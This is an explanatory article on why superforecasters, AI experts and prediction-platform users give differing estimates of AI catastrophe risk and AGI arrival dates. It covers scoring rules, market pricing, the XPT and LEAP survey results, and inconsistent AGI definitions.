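# Why forecasting communities disagree about AI risk and timelines

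## Who forecasts AI, and how is each group chosen and rewarded?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give either the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe before some year or the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Most published forecasts come from three communities. Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. Domain experts are people who know about AI or its risks, whatever their forecasting record. Platform crowds are the self-selected users of websites where people post predictions or trade on them. The three communities' AI forecasts differ widely, and part of the background to that disagreement is how each community chooses its members, what it rewards, and how it combines many opinions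 into one number.

### Superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament between five university teams. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded and ran it from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

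The Good Judgment Project required only an undergraduate degree and a willingness to try, according to a superforecaster quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015). At the end of each year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, with five teams of twelve in the second year, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues' *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next across all forecasters. Some experts the project consulted had expected the lucky winners to fall back towards the average. The superforecaster title therefore reflects a lasting skill, at least on questions that are settled within months or a year.

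The volunteers received up to $250 a season, regardless of how accurate they were. Accuracy earned them a score, a place in an elite team and the label "superforecaster", which has since acquired some commercial value. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes how Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, serves outside clients.

The team submitted a weighted aggregate of forecasts to IARPA. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the formula gave less weight to old forecasts and more weight to people who had better records or put in more effort. It could then move the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, on the reasoning that a group can collectively know more than its average forecast reflects. Studies of AI generally just report the median superforecaster's answer.

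Superforecasters also differ in how much they know about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, points out that the 33 who gave AGI dates in a 2022 study had little expertise in the subject. Samotsvety, a smaller group with an exceptional forecasting record, has engaged with AI much more deeply, but its members already considered AI important.

### Domain experts

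Nobody wins the title of AI expert in a tournament. Researchers decide whom to invite, and they have gone about it in different ways.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has surveyed thousands of people who had recently published AI papers, a group that extends well beyond the staff of the companies trying to build AGI. 80,000 Hours considers this breadth the survey's strength. Its weakness is that a person can publish for years on one type of algorithm without having to judge where the whole field is heading. AI researchers build their careers on papers and systems, and giving a badly wrong date on a questionnaire has almost no consequences for them.

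The other way is to use a standing panel, such as LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and that is due to last three years. At launch, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The organisers chose them for their eminence, and 30 of the 41 professors among the computer scientists work at top-20 institutions. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same survey. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. Some questions were settled within the first year, and the institute plans to use these to find out which individuals forecast well, but many others concern 2030 or 2040. The headline number is usually the median expert's forecast.

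The experts disagreed widely around that median. The institute asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI had discovered. Experts in the top quarter put it at 50%, and those in the bottom quarter at 10%. Profession does not account for the spread. When the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance. An economist on the panel is thus about as likely to disagree with another economist as with a computer scientist.

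Heads of AI companies are also experts, and they publicly predict much faster progress than the panel's median forecast. They can see systems that nobody outside their companies has used. They also raise money on the expectation that those systems will be powerful, and it is hard to know how much to discount their predictions for that reason.

### Platform crowds

Anyone can join a forecasting platform, so its users are the people who find the questions interesting. The four best-known platforms differ in what users put at stake.

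Metaculus rewards its forecasters mainly with reputation. Two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, started the site. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it is not a prediction market, because users buy no shares and stake no money. They enter a probability, or a spread of probabilities over possible dates, on questions with written resolution criteria, the rules that decide how a question is settled. The site keeps score, publishes leaderboards, and awards medals and some small prizes. In 2025 the Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament held three times a year, offered a prize pool of $5,000. The company compares its forecasters to Wikipedia editors.

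Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction for each question, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site hides it for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not influence later ones. Apart from recency, each forecaster counts equally. A contributor to the discussion in *Metaculus and medians* complains that forecasters who know the subject therefore cannot give their predictions more weight than those of people who are guessing. But the median also means that one user with an absurd forecast can hardly change the result. Forecasters receive their final scores when a question resolves, which takes weeks for many current-affairs questions and could take decades for a question about AGI.

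Manifold lets users bet more heavily on an opinion, but with play money. New users receive 1,000 units of "mana", which they cannot convert into cash, and spend it on shares that pay out if an event happens. The published forecast is the price of those shares. According to Manifold, traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and the site gives extra mana for daily streaks and for creating markets. Any user can write a question and normally decides how it resolves, with moderators stepping in only in exceptional cases. As a result, feedback can come fast, but the questions vary widely in quality. People disagree about whether play money makes forecasts worse. Servan-Schreiber (2026), who has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, says in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the idea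 that markets need real stakes.

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money, and their reward is profit. Kalshi is a federally regulated exchange in the United States. Its users must be at least 18, and Built In's *What Is Kalshi* lists eight states, including Ohio and Massachusetts, where legal disputes may block access. Traders on both platforms can profit long before the outcome is known. Someone who buys a contract at 40 cents can sell it at 60 cents next month and keep the difference, so much of the feedback comes from other traders changing their minds.

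Little of this money is bet on AI. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) found that sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's. Together the two venues handle billions of dollars a month. The analysis counted dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in volume, on which company would have the top model by a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly version using a leaderboard based on users' votes. The author is not neutral, since he used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that provides AI forecasters, but the volumes are large enough to leave little doubt that traders are mostly interested in other subjects.

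### How to score a probability

A probability forecast such as 70% can't simply be marked right or wrong, so a tournament needs a rule for scoring it. IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a question on whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. The outcome that happens counts as 1 and the other as 0, so a forecaster who gives 60% to his staying and 40% to his going scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32 if he stays and (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72 if he goes. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Many writers keep only one of the two squares, which halves every score (to 0.16 and 0.36 here) without changing the ranking of forecasters.

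The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. In its simplest version, the score is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p.

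Plausible-looking scoring rules often lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a dishonest 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability, which is proper. The honest forecast then averages −0.45, a higher score than the exaggerated forecast's −0.54.

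The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. By the same arithmetic, as long as a rare disaster does not occur, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores almost the same as one who gave it 1%, even though the second thought it ten times as likely.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about their average score, and in a contest they may care about other things. In a post on the incentive problems of tournaments, Sempere and a co-author observe that trying to finish among the top few differs from trying to be accurate, especially when there are few questions. Someone in the middle of the rankings may do best to gamble on extreme forecasts. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money according to the square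 of each forecaster's total score relative to the others, which it considers "essentially proper" when the questions are many and independent. The superforecaster title is also awarded for rank, so in principle it could encourage gambling too, but the tournament had hundreds of questions, and people who had won their places by gambling would have lost them the following year.

### How a price becomes a probability

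Real-money markets do without a scoring rule because traders with bad probabilities lose money. The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who believes the chance is 60% values the contract at 60 cents, so buying it at 50 cents brings an expected gain of 10 cents. Such traders buy, which raises the price, and people who think the chance is lower sell, which lowers it, until neither side sees enough profit to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* notes that if a contract on tomorrow's sunrise cost 20 cents, anyone could multiply their money by five overnight. A price of 40 cents therefore implies a probability of about 40%. This is approximate because it ignores fees and the interest traders give up while their money is tied up, and because whoever bets the most has the most influence on the price.

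Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, so the number shown may not be a price at which anyone can trade. If those offers are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%, but a buyer has to pay 40 cents. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

Arbitrage means buying and selling claims with the same payoff at different prices, for a profit that does not depend on what happens. Suppose two venues offer contracts on the same event, where "yes" pays $1 if the event happens and "no" pays $1 if it doesn't. "Yes" costs 40 cents on venue A and 55 cents on venue B, and "no" costs 45 cents on venue B. A trader can buy "yes" on A and "no" on B for 85 cents. Exactly one of the two contracts will pay $1, so the trader makes 15 cents before fees either way. As others copy the trade,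 both contracts become more expensive until the pair costs $1 and the profit is gone. The two venues then show the same probability. Economists call the principle behind this the law of one price, which says that two claims with the same payoff should cost the same. It holds only where the resolution criteria match and somebody can trade on both sides, so it does not apply to a Metaculus median or an expert's survey answer, which cannot be traded.

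## How far apart are the estimates, and has the gap narrowed?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the same questions about risks of disaster for humanity. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

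### Risk estimates in 2022

The tournament asked about AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction, in which it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these medians for superforecasters and AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
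| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. The ratios for 2030 are far larger, at 35 for catastrophe and 200 for extinction, but the extinction ratio compares one chance in 5,000 with one in a million, and few people have practice in telling such small probabilities apart. The estimates for 2100 are therefore a better guide to the size of the disagreement.

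Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). They came closest on nuclear war. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as an AI one. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the institute offered money for persuading others.

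Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still treated it as important. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. They may have thought that AI risk was smaller than nuclear risk but more neglected.

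### Forecasters who disagree with each other

Good forecasters disagreed with one another in 2022, which suggests that the dispute is not simply between people with forecasting records and people who know about AI. Samotsvety, a small group with an exceptional forecasting record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) before 2100 at 25%. Metaculus users gave 3.99% to an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 1.9% to extinction. Samotsvety's figure is six to thirteen times as high, though it measures a different event, since an AI could seize power without killing many people.

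Eleven Samotsvety members answered, and the group combined their answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, although the members were friends and colleagues who had discussed the subject together.

Part of the difference from Metaculus may come from who joined. Several members belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. The five who had not been heavily involved in it before joining gave a lower estimate as a group, 14%, but this was still at least three times the Metaculus figures. Preparation may also matter. Most members had read or skimmed Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI, and the group went through it section by section over several weeks. The member who ran the survey guessed that fewer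 than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done that much work. Even if he was right, it is hard to tell whether the reading corrected people's estimates or whether people who already found the argument plausible were more willing to spend weeks on it.

AI researchers outside forecasting tournaments were also worried. In Katja Grace's 2022 survey for AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI.

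### Dates for AGI

The table tracks forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It includes the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes regular forecasts and expects very fast progress.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | One AI system passes four tests | 2060 |
| October 2022 | XPT experts | Same | 2046 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus users | The site's "strong AGI" question | 2040 |
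| 2022 | AI researchers (Grace's survey) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 |
| 2023 | AI researchers (Grace's survey) | Same | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

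The XPT's four tests required a system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' and experts' medians were 14 years apart. Hadshar also reports forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. Superforecasters put the probability at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while experts put it at 45.5% and 85%. The experts' figures are uncertain because only 12 to 15 experts answered, and just five of them specialised in AI.

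Metaculus forecasts were already changing quickly by then, and one XPT team noted that the site's AGI date had come forward by 15 years within months, as companies released a series of impressive language and image models. The researchers in Grace's surveys were slower to change their forecasts. Their median date hardly moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), then came forward by about 12 years in a single year.

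By spring 2026 the order had reversed, with superforecasters expecting AGI sooner than experts did. In its eighth wave, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

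These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the experts' unconditional dates would be. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% overall chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional forecast would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the typical answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

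The same sum gives superforecasters about a 40% chance by 2047. They had given about 20% by 2050 on the Bostrom question, so their estimate appears to have doubled in less than four years. The experts' estimate fell from 45.5% to about 40%. The definitions differ, so the exact changes mean little, but most of the movement came from the superforecasters.

### A much wider gap among people who follow AI closely

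Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a founder of Samotsvety, both write for the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their forecasts for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

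On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development down, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to the best human researchers working without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

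Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put AI progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup of that size less than a 4% chance by November. They then extrapolated several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and its employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them. Most of these trends point to a superhuman researcher in 2027, and the employees' reports point to one in mid-2028.

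The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. Several of the trends rely on data from the same company, so they are not fully independent. But the forecast uses evidence from the autumn of 2026, which LEAP's panellists did not have in May.

The three-year gap between LEAP's superforecasters and experts is much smaller than the gap between those experts and Lifland and his co-authors. The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% overall. Lifland and his co-authors put the chance of a milestone at least as demanding at 35–65% by the end of 2027. LEAP's requirements on cost and commercial release, and the assumption that nobody slows development, explain only a little of this 12-year difference.

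Lifland's forecasts have also moved by more than three years. His median for AI that beats top experts was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, and in April he moved it about a year and a half earlier. The November forecast implies another jump of several years. For anyone who follows the evidence this closely, the month they answer a survey can affect their forecast more than the group they belong to.

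### Changed minds and changed panels

The difference between the two groups seems to have shrunk since 2022, partly because people changed their minds and partly because the organisers recruited different people.

The best evidence that forecasters have changed their minds comes from a question that LEAP asked twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It used statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium"). Panellists divided their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so new recruits can't have affected the result.

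Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much. The level superforecasters most often rated most likely was 7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, while experts most often chose 8 in both years. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

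No such comparison exists between the XPT and LEAP, and their experts differ in background. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted a figure from the full XPT report that 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Many of LEAP's eminent experts, such as its economists, work mainly on subjects other than AI risk.

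The label "expert" can cover very different mixes of people, even within one institute's work. The Forecasting Research Institute counts both economists and AI specialists as experts in LEAP's headline medians. Its separate study of AI's economic effects (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts as two groups, alongside 38 highly accurate forecasters.

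The effect of a new panel is easiest to see in the risk estimates. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP used almost the same definition of AI catastrophe as the XPT but asked for probabilities under different rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), next to those from the XPT:

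| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even when they assume that AI will equal the best humans by 2030, LEAP's experts give a lower probability for 2100 than the XPT's experts gave without assuming anything. The two groups are mostly different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. If a typical LEAP expert gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance and slow progress the rest, their overall probability is 4%, about twice the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The gap would then have shrunk from sixfold to twofold, even if nobody had changed their mind.

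The written summary of Wave 9 gives median catastrophe estimates only for experts. Superforecasters have clearly come closer to experts on AGI dates and AI's general importance, but those results don't establish that they have also come closer on the chance that AI kills hundreds of millions of people.

### Where the two groups already agree

Superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. Wave 9 respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial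 release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The panellists' written explanations suggest why people who agree about smaller events can still disagree about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Some panellists expected early disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything so large could happen. Someone who reasons this way can give the smaller event a 70% chance and still think the larger one very unlikely.

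The groups had also come close to agreeing on part of the subject before 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in 2025, both specialists and superforecasters expected that sufficiently capable large language models would make man-made epidemics more likely. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's questions that resolved by mid-2025.

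LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, found that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions about the AI industry. Experts expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and superforecasters expected 86, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Where the groups differed, experts tended to predict more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The medians don't show how much individual forecasts varied. On a test of hard programming problems, the median expert expected AI to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

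A few months later, superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts did. Wave 8 asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Wave 5, in early 2026, had asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, and the institute's summary described the superforecasters as bullish. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objected to that word in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), saying the full report was more nuanced.

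Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. Experts and superforecasters both thought that American chatbot users would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and about $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that both groups also expected fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI progress is faster. Experts expected the speed of progress to make a larger difference than superforecasters did, with 500,000 deaths in 2050 if it is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

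### How much of the risk gap comes from timelines?

People who expect AGI soon usually also give higher probabilities of catastrophe, so it is natural to suppose that the dispute about risk is really one about dates. Wave 9's figures make it possible to check. Call the probability of rapid progress w, and assume for simplicity that progress is otherwise slow (LEAP also had a scenario in between). With the experts' medians for 2100, the overall probability of an AI catastrophe is

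10% × w + 2% × (1 − w).

A person who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets a risk estimate of 1% + 1.8% = 2.8%, while someone who gives it a 60% chance gets 6% + 0.8% = 6.8%. They disagree sharply about the next few years of AI, yet the second estimate is only about 2.4 times the first. Even if one person were certain that rapid progress would happen and the other were certain that it wouldn't, their estimates would differ only fivefold.

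Some published gaps are much larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people with opposing views worked on the question together. The concerned side gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical side gave 0.12%, a more than hundredfold difference. Wave 9 covered a different event, but no value of w produces a number as high as 20% or as low as 0.12%. To give estimates this far apart, people have to disagree about how dangerous a given amount of progress would be.

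We can't take w directly from LEAP's own scenario forecasts, because panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how probable each scenario was. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the difference.

A more serious objection is that Wave 9's scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. "Slow" progress until then still leaves 70 years this century in which AGI could arrive and do harm, and the experts' 2% includes that possibility. Someone who thought AGI would almost certainly not be built this century could reasonably put the risk far below 2%, and timelines would then explain a hundredfold gap, but superforecasters gave AGI about a 75% chance by 2100 in the XPT's Bostrom question and 80% in LEAP.

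The survey that followed the XPT tests the idea more directly, because it asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compare the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. Even when assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave half the risk that experts had given without that assumption. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, so superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI alone may have been lower still.

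Samotsvety answered a similar question in 2022, with nearly the same definition of AGI. Its members gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and those who had come from outside effective altruism gave 23%. Their question set no end date for the catastrophe, and it counted disasters that leave survivors but no prospect of recovery. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction when the cutoff was 2200 instead of 2100.

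## Are the groups answering the same question?

A good deal of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive exists because the communities have been answering different questions. A forecast of AGI in 2033 does not contradict a forecast of 2050 if the two forecasters mean different things by AGI. Differences in the question explain much less of the disagreement about catastrophe, because the best-measured gaps on that subject come from studies that gave everyone the same wording.

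### What would count as AGI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria for both. The "weakly general" system has to converse well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot prize, and score 90% on puzzles that test common-sense understanding of language. It also has to reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "general" system has to pass the XPT's tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, scoring 90% on the last two. It also has to assemble a model Ferrari instead of learning *Montezuma's Revenge*.

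80,000 Hours considers the second list too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, and too lax because nothing on it requires long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could do most remote jobs but fail the model car test, or pass all four tests but be unable to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus median for this question was 2033 in February 2026, but that is not a forecast of when AI will replace remote workers.

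Looser criteria cause another problem, because people can trade in the same market at the same price without agreeing on what they are betting on. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, part of a series of markets that runs to 2048, described AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and that learns quickly and from experience. The user who wrote the question later deleted their account, so nobody could clarify the description. A moderator, who disclosed heavy bets against AGI arriving soon, suggested copying the rules of a market based on a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person. One trader replied that they had put money into this market because they thought the Turing test was a bad criterion. Others preferred a "drop-in remote worker" as the criterion, but another trader objected that such a worker might do its job without learning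 quickly.

Contracts on company announcements are easier to settle, but they don't measure what AI can do. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a Kalshi contract that pays out if any company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI. A claim to have an "AGI-like" system doesn't count. Traders put the chance at 71% before 2030. The contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* depends only on an announcement by OpenAI, and traders put the chance of that at 44% before 2030. A company might announce AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the term so as not to alarm regulators.

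LEAP's AGI question leaves out physical work, and the panel itself decides whether AGI exists. A panelist who expects the others to be slow to accept the evidence should therefore give a later date than when they expect the technology to arrive. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post also requires AI to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote refers to "top human performance", which is a higher bar.

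| Forecast | What has to happen | Includes robotics? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four easier tests | No | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes four harder tests | Yes | Metaculus |
| Manifold, AGI before 2026 | AI can do any intellectual task a human can | No | The question's creator, or moderators |
| Kalshi, any company | A company says it has achieved AGI | No | The company |
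| LEAP | AI outperforms 90% of professionals at non-physical work | No | A majority of the panel |

Different criteria can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. 80,000 Hours treats the XPT's AGI question as having the same definition as Metaculus's, but the XPT's version did not require an AI to assemble the model car. If robotics is the hardest test, the XPT's criteria were easier to meet. Yet its superforecasters gave a median of 2060 when Metaculus users gave 2040, so the two groups might have been even further apart with identical criteria.

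### Medians that don't add up

Metaculus users have seemed to contradict themselves about how long it would take to get from weakly general to general AI. At one point, their median dates for the two milestones were April 2026 and January 2031, 57 months apart, but the median answer to another Metaculus question about the number of months between them was 25.82. (That question's title says "superintelligent AI", but *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports that it used the same definition as the general AI question.) The discrepancy remained at the end of October 2025, when the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed median dates of October 2027 and June 2033, 68 months apart, and a median gap of 32.8 months.

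One commenter suspected an unexploited arbitrage opportunity. Another pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, even if the same people answer every question and each of them is perfectly consistent. Three imaginary forecasters are enough to show this:

| Forecaster | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
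| B | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| C | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2027 and 2034, seven years apart, but the median gap is two years. The median date for weakly general AI is B's forecast and the median date for general AI is C's, so subtracting one from the other gives a gap that nobody predicted. Means don't have this problem. The mean dates are four years and eight months apart, which is also the mean gap.

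This shows that the Metaculus figures could be consistent with each other, but other causes may have contributed to the apparent mismatch. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast one date and about 1,800 the other, but only 332 had forecast the gap between them, so the groups of forecasters were different. Some users may also have updated one forecast and forgotten the others.

The choice between a median and a mean also affects comparisons between platforms. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria exactly. In April 2026 it showed a mean date of 2036, while a copy of the Metaculus page on Longterm Wiki showed a median of September 2032 the month before. Metaculus's October 2025 forecast had a median of June 2033, and its middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A distribution skewed this far towards later dates usually has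 a mean later than its median, so the four-year difference may reflect little or no disagreement.

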